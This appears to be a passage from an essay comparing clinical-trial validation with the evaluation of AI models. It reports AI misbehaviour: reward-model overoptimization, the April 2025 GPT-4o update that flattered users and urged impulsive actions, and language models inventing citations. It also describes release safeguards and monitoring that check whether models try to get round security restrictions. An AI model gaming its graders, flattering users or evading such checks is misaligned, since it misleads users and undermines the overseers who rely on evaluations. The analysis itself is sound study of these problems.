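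The larger difficulty is that a held-out grader may make the same mistakes as the one used in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) studied this with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that they will not all overrate the same output. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores to a trained policy's outputs, and that training against an ensemble reduced overoptimization. Ensembles whose members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage.

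Even the best ensembles did not eliminate the problem. In one task, all the reward models gave higher scores to answers formatted as lists. No way of combining the scores could correct this shared bias, so the policy produced more and more lists.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose several graders have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging n graders leaves this share of the error variance:

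r + (1 − r)/n

If graders' errors are independent, averaging five graders leaves 20% of a single grader's error variance. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.6, averaging five leaves 68%, and averaging a thousand still leaves 60%. Similarly, adding analysts to a cough trial does not help when they all mishear throat-clearing in the same way.

Later work suggests that using models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that resembled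 them. These results are mostly about answering questions, and errors in grading open-ended work may be more or less correlated, but they are still evidence against treating a second company's model as an independent check.

A different kind of check is more likely to have different errors. For clinical notes, that could mean searching the transcript for every number in the note. For code, a maintainer could use the program for a week.

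### How a held-out check wears out

Even a grader with independent errors becomes less reliable once developers use its scores to choose among models. Suppose a developer has 100 saved versions of a model, each of which would pass exactly half of all possible test questions. On a held-out test of 400 questions, luck typically moves each score by about 2.5 percentage points. If these errors are independent across versions, the best of the 100 will score about 56%, which is six points too high even though the developer never trained on the test.

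Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how bad this can get when each choice depends on earlier results. They generated data with 10,000 variables and assigned the labels at random, so no rule could be expected to predict new labels correctly more than half the time. They imitated an analyst who keeps the variables that look useful in both the training data and the held-out data. A rule built from 500 such variables was right about 63% of the time on the held-out data and 50% on new data.

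Their remedy was to limit what the analyst learns about the held-out data. The analyst submits each question to a program that computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers are close, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. This lets the analyst ask many more questions before the held-out data stop being reliable.

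Reusing a test set has sometimes done less damage in practice than this experiment might suggest. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

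That is reassuring about luck, which fresh questions can fix, but less so about the grader's biases. If a held-out grader overrates lists, choosing the version it scores highest will favour versions that write lists, however many new questions the developer adds. Picking one of 100 versions puts much less optimization pressure on the held-out grader than thousands of training updates would, but developers who repeat the exercise for every model and every change to the training recipe may gradually turn the check into a second training signal. I expect a grader that developers consult once, just before release, to stay informative for much longer than one they consult every day.

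### Outside assessors

Merck's recount does not meet the strict definition of independent outcome validation, because Merck, whose drug was being judged, organized it. It was still credible because the analysts did not know who had taken the drug and Merck had agreed on the design of the validation studies with the FDA beforehand. The FDA's statisticians also worked from the trial data, so they could restate a 15% relative reduction as one or two fewer coughs an hour.

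AI developers have recently begun to give outsiders more of this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

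These arrangements address the developer's control over what to test and which results to publish, which no held-out grader can fix. The FDA could refuse to let Merck sell gefapixant until the count was sound, and its refusal led to the recount. METR and the other assessors, by contrast, do not license models, so their findings change a release only if the developer, its customers or a government acts on them.

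Access also does not guarantee independent evidence, because assessors who rerun a company's own graders will reproduce those graders' errors. Similarly, the FDA would have learned little by adding up Merck's original cough counts again. To check a claimed improvement, assessors would need to sample outputs themselves from before and after training and grade them without knowing which is which, using a method that the developer has not already used to choose the model.

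## Two confirmatory trials that contradicted earlier results

Gefapixant reduced coughing by only about half as much as an earlier, smaller trial had suggested. Early results often shrink when retested, and sometimes they disappear. A confirmatory trial tests an earlier finding in new patients, with the measure and the analysis fixed beforehand. Inhaled nitric oxide for lung fibrosis failed such a trial on the same measure, recorded by a wearable device, that had made it look promising. The gene therapy Elevidys failed one on a motor score, although results on several other measures favoured it. The FDA then approved it for more patients.

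### Nitric oxide and active minutes

Fibrosis scars the lungs and can raise the pressure in the arteries that supply them. Inhaled nitric oxide widens the blood vessels next to the parts of the lung that still take in air, which should make exercise easier. Bellerophon Therapeutics developed a portable device that delivers the gas in pulses through a tube in the nose. The company measured the benefit by the minutes a day patients spent on moderate to vigorous activity, such as walking, climbing stairs or yard work, as recorded by a wearable monitor.

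Two small mid-stage (phase 2) trials gave encouraging results. In the first, 23 patients received nitric oxide and 18 received a placebo for eight weeks. Active time fell by 26% on placebo and rose on average with the drug. The second trial lasted 16 weeks and gave a higher dose to about two-thirds of its 44 patients. Bellerophon reported a benefit over placebo of 14 active minutes a day, or 20% (p = 0.02), and an improvement of a few points on questionnaires about breathing. In both trials, as in DETERMINE, the gap came largely from a decline in the placebo group. *The acute effect of inhaled nitric oxide on the exercise capacity* (Freidkin, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the drug did not improve six-minute walking distance in either trial.

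Bellerophon took active minutes forward as the primary endpoint of its phase 3 trial, REBUILD. The lead investigator said in Healio's *Inhaled nitric oxide improves exercise capacity in patients at risk* (2019) that the FDA had agreed to this. When the first patient joined, the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reported that the trial would enrol 300. Bellerophon later reduced the target to 145, which it said still gave the trial more than 90% power at a strict threshold of p = 0.01.

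After 16 weeks, the change in active time was 5.49 minutes a day worse on nitric oxide than on placebo (p = 0.26). The two groups' walking distances differed by 0.19 metres. Total activity was slightly better on the drug and questionnaire results were slightly better on placebo, but these differences were all well within what chance could produce. Bellerophon called the result conclusive and stopped the trial.

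The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −15 to +4 minutes. REBUILD is no evidence that nitric oxide makes people less active, since a drug with no effect would produce a negative estimate half the time. But the interval rules out a 14-minute benefit in the patients REBUILD enrolled.

### How a lucky result gets chosen

In the second phase 2 trial, the 14-minute gain had a p-value of 0.02, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of about 6 minutes. With a standard error that large, an estimated gain must reach about 12 minutes to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is smaller than that, the result can be significant only when chance error inflates the estimate.

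| True benefit (minutes a day) | Chance of a significant benefit | Average estimate when significant (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 14 |
| 3 | 7% | 14 |
| 6 | 17% | 15 |
| 14 | 65% | 17 |

A significant result from such a trial would look much the same whether the drug did nothing or added six minutes. Anyone who follows up only the significant results and plans the next trial around the effects observed will usually find a smaller effect. Manheim and Garrabrant described the same selection on error with test scores.

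Measuring several outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent outcomes, a drug that does nothing has a 22% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on at least one. If the trial is then repeated with that outcome as the only primary endpoint, the chance of a false positive in both trials is about 0.6%. Outcomes in real trials are correlated, so ten of them give fewer than ten independent chances of a false positive.

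Luck is not an entirely convincing explanation for the earlier nitric oxide results, because both small trials favoured the drug on the same measure. But the second trial was a weaker test than REBUILD, because it had several exploratory endpoints and active minutes was not its primary endpoint.

REBUILD's patients may also have differed from those in the earlier trials. In *Inhaled nitric oxide in fibrotic and advanced interstitial lung disease*, Nakahara, Hirao and colleagues (2026) pooled four trials with 274 patients and found no clear effect on active minutes. Results varied between the trials, but nearly all the variation disappeared when they left REBUILD out. Only 41% of REBUILD's patients had high pressure in the lung arteries, compared with 71% and 61% in the two phase 2 trials, and these are the patients nitric oxide should help most. However, Freidkin and colleagues tested the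 same device in 44 patients and found no gain in walking distance, even among the 26 with high pressure. They gave only a single short dose and did not measure daily activity, so their trial doesn't settle whether the difference in patients explains REBUILD's result.

Chance and selection remain the most likely explanation. The drug may benefit only patients with high pressure, but confirming that would require a separate trial. There is no sign of a faulty sensor, since the company used activity monitors throughout, or of the drug doing harm by another route. The early estimate of the proxy was wrong, so the failure did not depend on whether the proxy reflected how patients felt.

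A developer who suspects that a model's best score was lucky can repeat the evaluation on new questions, perhaps within a day. The REBUILD trial took about two and a half years. It started in December 2020, according to Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, and ended in mid-2023.

### A gene therapy approved on a protein level

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 5,000. A faulty gene leaves the muscles without working dystrophin, a protein that helps hold muscle cells together, and most boys with the disease lose the ability to walk between 10 and 14. The full gene is too large for the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, so Sarepta Therapeutics designed a shortened gene that makes micro-dystrophin, a protein about a third of the normal size. Patients receive the treatment, Elevidys, in a single infusion.

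In Sarepta's first randomized trial, Study 102, 20 boys received Elevidys and 21 received a placebo. Elevidys clearly raised micro-dystrophin but did not clearly improve scores on the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, in which an examiner scores 17 activities, such as standing and climbing, from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 34. *Expression of SRP-9001 dystrophin and stabilization of motor function*, the trial's published report, attributed the unclear result to differences in how well the two groups could move at the start. It highlighted boys aged four and five, who were better matched and whose scores rose by 2.5 points relative to placebo (p = 0.017).

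The FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval, with micro-dystrophin as the surrogate endpoint. In June 2023 the agency granted the approval for boys aged four and five who could walk, on the condition that Study 301, already under way, verify a clinical benefit. The approval letter gave an improved North Star score after 52 weeks as an example of such a benefit.

Study 301 treated 63 boys aged four to seven with Elevidys and 62 with placebo. Sarepta sized the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a 2.2-point difference. Both groups improved, as boys of this age often do. The Elevidys group gained 2.57 points and the placebo group 1.92, a difference of 0.65 points (p = 0.24). The confidence interval for the difference excluded 2.2 points.

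Thomas Zhou, the FDA's statistical reviewer, set the results of the two trials side by side. For the timed tests, a negative number favours Elevidys.

| Difference from placebo (95% interval) | Study 102, week 48 | Study 301, week 52 |
|---|---|---|
| North Star score, all boys (points) | 0.82 (−1.03 to 2.67) | 0.65 (−0.45 to 1.74) |
| North Star score, ages 4–5 | 2.47 (0.52 to 4.43) | 1.32 (−0.23 to 2.87) |
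| North Star score, ages 6–7 | −0.70 (−3.02 to 1.62) | 0.06 (−1.52 to 1.64) |
| Time to rise from the floor (seconds) | −0.50 (−1.22 to 0.23) | −0.64 (−1.06 to −0.23) |
| Time to walk or run 10 metres (seconds) | 0.49 (−0.08 to 1.06) | −0.42 (−0.71 to −0.13) |

The benefit in the youngest boys, which had stood out in Study 102, shrank by about half. One would expect this if that age group had stood out partly by chance, although the interval still includes a useful effect.

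Study 301 also shows how much can depend on fixing the time point before seeing the data. At week 24, boys on Elevidys led by 1.14 points on the North Star score, with an interval of 0.03 to 2.26. If Sarepta had been free to choose the main visit afterward, it could have reported a success.

Boys in the trial also wore a device that measured their strides in daily life. The endpoint was stride velocity 95th centile, the speed that only a child's fastest 5% of strides exceed. It improved by 0.1 metres per second relative to placebo (interval 0.00 to 0.19, p = 0.04), from a starting average of about 1.8. In *Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals*, Rabbia, Guridi Ormazabal and colleagues (2024) found that this measure picks up decline sooner than the North Star score does. Several of them work for Roche, Sarepta's partner outside the United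 States, or for Sysnav, which makes a device that measures stride velocity.

The measure is a reasonable one to try because it is sensitive to decline, but this result is not secure. The interval touches zero, and the comparison covers 57 of the 63 boys on Elevidys and 61 of the 62 on placebo, so more data were missing from the treated group. A timed 100-metre walk or run, which might be expected to agree with the measure, showed no clear difference.

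### The case for refusing and the case for approving

Zhou recommended against full approval. The analysis plan tested the North Star score first and allowed no other formal tests if that one failed. This order keeps the chance of a false success at 5% however many outcomes a company lists, but only if testing stops at the first failure. Study 301 had nine secondary endpoints, several of them tests of walking or climbing, and Zhou argued that without that limit on false successes, nobody could attribute the favourable results to the drug. The 10-metre test result had also been in the opposite direction in Study 102.

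In the FDA's *Office Director Memorandum* (2024), Lola Fashoyin-Aje agreed with the reviewers and thought it highly likely that the secondary differences were due to chance. She also doubted the surrogate. Study 301 had muscle samples from only a quarter of its patients, and those samples neither confirmed nor ruled out a link between micro-dystrophin and movement.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for some of these results than for others. A common but fairly strict correction for ten outcomes requires a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Stride velocity (0.040) and the four-stair climb (0.041) are well above that threshold, but time to rise from the floor (0.0025) and the 10-metre test (0.0048) are below it. Multiple testing alone is therefore not enough to dismiss those last two results, and Fashoyin-Aje's judgment looks too strong for time to rise, which favoured Elevidys in both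 trials.

The 10-metre result is less convincing. A rough average of the two trials, with more weight on the larger one, puts the benefit at about 0.2 seconds, with an interval that just includes zero. (Zhou did not pool the trials because the patients, the dose and the manufactured product differed.)

Unblinding is another possible explanation. Investigators attributed 235 adverse events to treatment in the Elevidys group and 43 in the placebo group. Vomiting and nausea were among the most common, so some families may have guessed which treatment their son had received. A timed test depends partly on how hard a child tries, so encouragement could explain some of the half-second difference.

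In *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2024), Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. He accepted that the trial had missed its primary endpoint but considered the evidence as a whole.

He first argued that a shortened dystrophin protein can plausibly work, because some people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have large deletions in the dystrophin gene and yet keep much of their strength. He then pointed out that the results of the timed tests agreed. The FDA had accepted time to rise and the stair climb as primary endpoints when it approved two other Duchenne drugs, so he did not regard them as obscure measures found after a search. He also argued that the infusion might reach only part of a child's muscle, which would explain the modest and variable effects in the trial.

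Marks converted the gains to speeds and compared them with published estimates of the smallest change that matters to patients. The gain on the stair climb was well above that threshold, and the gain on the 10-metre test was slightly below it. The memo lists the gain in rising speed as 0.4 per second, which is outside its own interval of 0.02 to 0.07. The intended figure is probably 0.04, which would still exceed the threshold of 0.023.

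The North Star score is also coarse, which supports his argument. A boy who gets up from the floor unaided scores 2 whether he takes three seconds or four, so timing him can show an improvement that the score doesn't. But Sarepta knew how the score worked when it chose it as the primary endpoint.

The weakest part of Marks's case is the link between the protein and movement. Among 17 treated boys with muscle samples, those with more micro-dystrophin tended to do better on the 10-metre test and the stair climb, and the protein level accounted for about a third of the variation in each. It had no clear link with time to rise, the strongest of the clinical results. As CAST showed, patients who respond well on a surrogate may also have been healthier to begin with. The evidence suggests that the surrogate rose a great deal while function improved a little or not at all. It does not suggest a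 surrogate paradox, since no measure showed that Elevidys clearly made movement worse.

Marks overruled three FDA offices in June 2024. He gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. The evidence for patients who could not walk came from eight patients in a trial without a control group. Six of them lost 3.8 points on a test of arm function, compared with 6.3 points among untreated patients in a separate study. Marks also relied on micro-dystrophin, the surrogate whose value Study 301 had left in doubt.

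Fashoyin-Aje had wanted to ask Sarepta for another randomized trial, in the patients the company thought most likely to benefit. She warned that a broad approval would make such a trial very hard to run, since few families would accept a placebo when they could get the treatment from a doctor.

### Deaths, a narrower label and longer follow-up

No patient died in the first year of Study 301, but 14 of the 63 boys on Elevidys (22%) had a serious adverse event, compared with 5 of the 62 on placebo (8%). The treated group was too small to reliably detect rare dangers, since seeing no deaths among 63 boys is compatible with a true risk of death of almost 5%.

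In 2025 Sarepta reported that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, then paused them, and resumed about a week later for patients who could walk. That November the FDA withdrew its approval for patients who could not walk. It also added a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about serious liver injury and liver failure, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 treated patients to study the risk.

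The deaths occurred in the group for which Marks had the least evidence of benefit and, as he acknowledged, limited safety data. A modest and uncertain gain in function is harder to justify when the risk is death rather than vomiting. The deaths do not show whether Elevidys helps younger boys.

Later results have been more favourable, but they come from a weaker comparison. Sarepta reported in January 2026 that boys treated at the start of Study 301 were moving better after three years than similar untreated boys from outside the trial. The boys on placebo became eligible for Elevidys after the first year, so the randomized comparison ended at week 52. Boys from other studies may differ in their care, steroid treatment or effort on the tests, and statistical matching removes only recorded differences. The remaining differences could explain a moderate gap, but a very large one would be hard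 to explain this way, particularly once the untreated boys start to lose the ability to walk.

Doctors and families seem to have become more cautious or found alternatives. Fidler reported in July 2026 that sales of Elevidys were declining and that Sarepta faced new competition (*Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

### Large heart trials before and after registration

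Two trials are too few to show how often prespecification changes a trial's conclusion. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) tried to measure this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* by examining 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the institute that sponsored CAST. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

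The date matters because the US government opened a public trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Researchers began to state their primary outcome there in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance secondary result as the primary one later. Kaplan and Irvin noted that 12 of the 25 newer trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If investigators could have called those outcomes primary, the newer trials might have looked almost as successful as the older ones.

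This is suggestive, but the study cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary care improved, so a new treatment had less room to add a benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin checked some rival explanations and found, for instance, that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed. But nearly all the later trials were registered and almost none of the earlier ones were, so they could not compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period.

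Investigators in CAST and other large trials had also fixed their outcomes and sample sizes in advance in the 1980s, before registration began. The registry would therefore have changed little for some of the 30 older trials.

An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004) found more direct evidence by comparing the published reports of 102 Danish trials with the protocols submitted to ethics committees. In 62% of the trials, the report had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome. Such switching would tend to inflate success rates. How much of the fall from 57% to 8% it explains is unknown, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

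### How often accelerated approvals hold up

Accelerated approval is the main medical example of staged confirmation, and most of its record comes from cancer drugs. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff found 46 uses of these drugs that were granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 and had more than five years of follow-up.

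| Outcome after more than five years | Approved uses (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still unresolved | 7 (15%) |

Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 approvals (43%). The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one on weaker evidence. Of all 48 conversions in the study, including later ones, 19 were based on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Progression-free survival is often a proxy too, so a conversion does not always mean that someone checked the target outcome.

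The other drugs may still have helped patients. Some trials were unfinished, and some may have been too small to detect longer survival or may have obscured it by letting patients on the comparison treatment switch to the new drug. A system that allows early access should expect some failures, because approving only drugs certain to succeed would defeat its purpose. The harder question is how long patients keep taking a drug that will eventually fail.

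A drug can stay on sale for a long time after accelerated approval without a confirmed benefit. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those were past their planned completion dates. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

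Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also speeds up withdrawal, which seems to have been getting faster already. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied.

Elevidys met the timing standard well. Its confirmatory trial, Study 301, had enrolled its patients before the approval, and the first-year data were ready within three months. Most accelerated approvals wait longer for confirmatory data. The dispute over Elevidys was about what a negative result required.

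### Who can set a failed trial aside

Both failures were visible because the trials had specified their primary endpoints in advance. Bellerophon had chosen active minutes, so it could not present another measure as REBUILD's main result. Sarepta argued from secondary endpoints, but everyone could see that they were secondary. Prespecifying a measure does not make it a good one, however. If the North Star score was too coarse to detect Elevidys's effect, prespecifying it committed the trial to the wrong measure.

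Staged confirmation supplies new evidence, unlike reanalyzing the old data. It works best when the second stage continues a randomized comparison for long enough and someone is prepared to act on the result. Study 301 compared patients for only one year, though the disease develops over decades. The wider approval then made another randomized comparison in the same patients much less likely.

Both safeguards depend on someone choosing to act on them. After REBUILD, Bellerophon decided to stop, and it had little evidence to offset the result because the secondary endpoints also showed no improvement. With Elevidys, the approval letter had said only that the FDA "may" withdraw the drug if the trial failed, and Marks had the authority to decide otherwise. He had used that authority before, when he granted accelerated approval in 2023, also against his reviewers' advice.

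Some discretion is reasonable, because a rule that always refused a drug after a missed primary endpoint would sometimes keep a useful treatment from children who have few others, and a p-value of 0.24 does not show that a drug has no effect. But deciding which results count after seeing them restores the freedom that prespecification had removed. Marks would have had a stronger case if the FDA and Sarepta had agreed beforehand which secondary results would justify approval if the trial missed its primary endpoint, and how large those results had to be. The FDA did publish the memos on both sides, so outsiders can compare his reasons with his reviewers'. They can seldom do this when an AI company waives its own release criteria.

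## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattering users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the new version was too eager to please. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

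OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Both accounts describe how OpenAI made the decision, but neither gives the test scores or sample sizes needed to work out how much the model's behaviour changed.

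### What the update changed

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

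OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a frank one, while each of three new signals scores it 1 point above. Each new signal added takes a quarter of the total weight from the main one. With one new signal, the flattering answer is still 1.25 points behind, but with all three it is 0.25 points ahead. If the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the flattering answer over the frank one by about 12.

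OpenAI's explanation for the flattery remains a suspicion. OpenAI first said plainly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

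OpenAI established that the updated model was more sycophantic than the one it replaced, so something in the update caused the problem. Finding the cause would have required retraining the model with different combinations of the three changes, eight in total including none and all. OpenAI did not report doing this.

### What the checks showed

Three kinds of check informed the decision to release the update.

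| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives some users the new version | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Whether its behaviour seemed right | Some felt it was slightly off |

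The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it knew of the risk. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related issues, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

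OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good results on its measures outweighed a vague warning from testers. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

### The release as a trial

The target outcome was whether the model's answers served its users, even when a useful answer was unwelcome. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the surrogate. The A/B test came closest to a clinical trial because it compared versions of the model among real users, but it too measured how much users liked and used the model.

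Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were therefore part of both the training signal and the test. If flattery earns approval that an answer doesn't deserve, a larger A/B test would only measure that approval more precisely. A second trial of a sleeping pill would have the same problem if it, like the first, counted stillness as sleep.

If OpenAI's suspicion is right, the sleep tracker is a closer comparison than CAST, because the measure itself rewarded the flattery. A short test may also have been poor at predicting even approval, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Chance can't be ruled out without the figures, but nothing in either account suggests it.

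Prespecifying the measures OpenAI was already using would not have helped, because a rule to release any model with good offline tests and a favourable A/B test would have let the update through. A fixed limit on sycophancy would probably have stopped it, because the problem was plain enough for OpenAI to recognize within three days of the rollout. A developer could test for sycophancy fairly easily by giving the old and new models the same questions, having the user suggest a wrong answer to each, and counting how often each model agrees.

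Another rule would be to let any expert tester block a release. That would also have stopped this update, but it could stop many good ones. If each of ten testers has a 5% chance of disliking a good model, and their judgments are independent, at least one will object about 40% of the time. A more practical rule would be to delay the release until someone has identified what specifically bothers the tester and tested for it. OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh such warnings against good scores, just as the FDA had none for weighing Elevidys's secondary results against its failed primary endpoint.

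### Release criteria and staged review

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat personality, deception and other behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the right problem, but OpenAI did not state what level of sycophancy would stop a release.

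OpenAI already had written criteria for more extreme dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company must also reduce the risk during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

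In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach one of these thresholds, the Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to apply stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Whether safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently" is a judgment, and people can still disagree about it after seeing the results, as Merck and the FDA did about how large a reduction in coughing was worthwhile.

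OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a staged process. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the stages as follows.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
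|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Release | Use by the public and other organizations | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, investigations after the event |

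Before its staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use, and outside parties test the most capable models. OpenAI said it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

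This is closer to the usual sequence of drug trials, which expose more people as evidence accumulates, than to accelerated approval. Each stage can supply new evidence, but only about what people do with the model at that stage. An employee who uses it to write code gives it few chances to encourage a rash personal decision. The April update had also gone through a limited stage, the A/B test, before its full release, and another stage that measured approval would probably have produced the same result.

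OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI regards that as an aspiration for now. Such a requirement could make a developer examine a new reward signal before optimizing a model against it.

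### Predictions registered before the results

Some machine-learning researchers have adopted preregistration, a stricter form of prespecification in which they record their hypotheses and methods before they have results. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a comparison of two training methods, fixed its hypotheses and success criterion on 7 September 2026 and its predictions on 12 September, the day before the first training job started.

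Even with preregistration, researchers must decide what to do when a study departs from its plan and whether an ambiguous result fulfills a prediction. Under the plan for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), any recorded departure would reduce every claim to "descriptive only", and the researchers followed this rule. For *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers saved a digital fingerprint of each prediction before the run finished, so that any later change to the wording would be detectable. They still revised one outcome from untestable to a partial success after a further evaluation.

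*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is a preregistered study of why language models invent references. One explanation is that a model cannot recall a real source and writes something plausible instead. Another is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, because the people or programs judging them seldom check the references.

Naboulsi asked twelve models 900 questions about well-known works, real but obscure works, and works that did not exist. The models came from three families, each with a base model trained only to continue text and versions from three later stages of training. Before querying them, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models and rules for excluding data, along with a title for the paper in case each experiment found nothing.

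The main registered prediction, that fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about obscure works, failed. On those questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. But fabrication also rose steeply on the other questions. Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, and the additional factor for obscure works was only 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi then added three models, which raised the chance of detecting the predicted effect from 73% to 83%. The additional factor fell to 0.93, slightly in the wrong direction.

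The rise from 4.8% to 56.7% could have causes other than rewards. Base models seldom cite anything, so they have fewer chances to invent a source. In one family, the base model gave citations in 5% of its answers and the final version in 76%. Most of the rise had also appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward for its own. Without the registered prediction, it would have been easy to present the rise as evidence that rewards cause fabrication.

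Another prediction was correct. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34% to 74% in models with further training but fell from 9% to 1% in the original base models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the trained models' rate only to about 45%, so length does not explain most of the effect. However, one base model added later also fabricated more when asked for citations.

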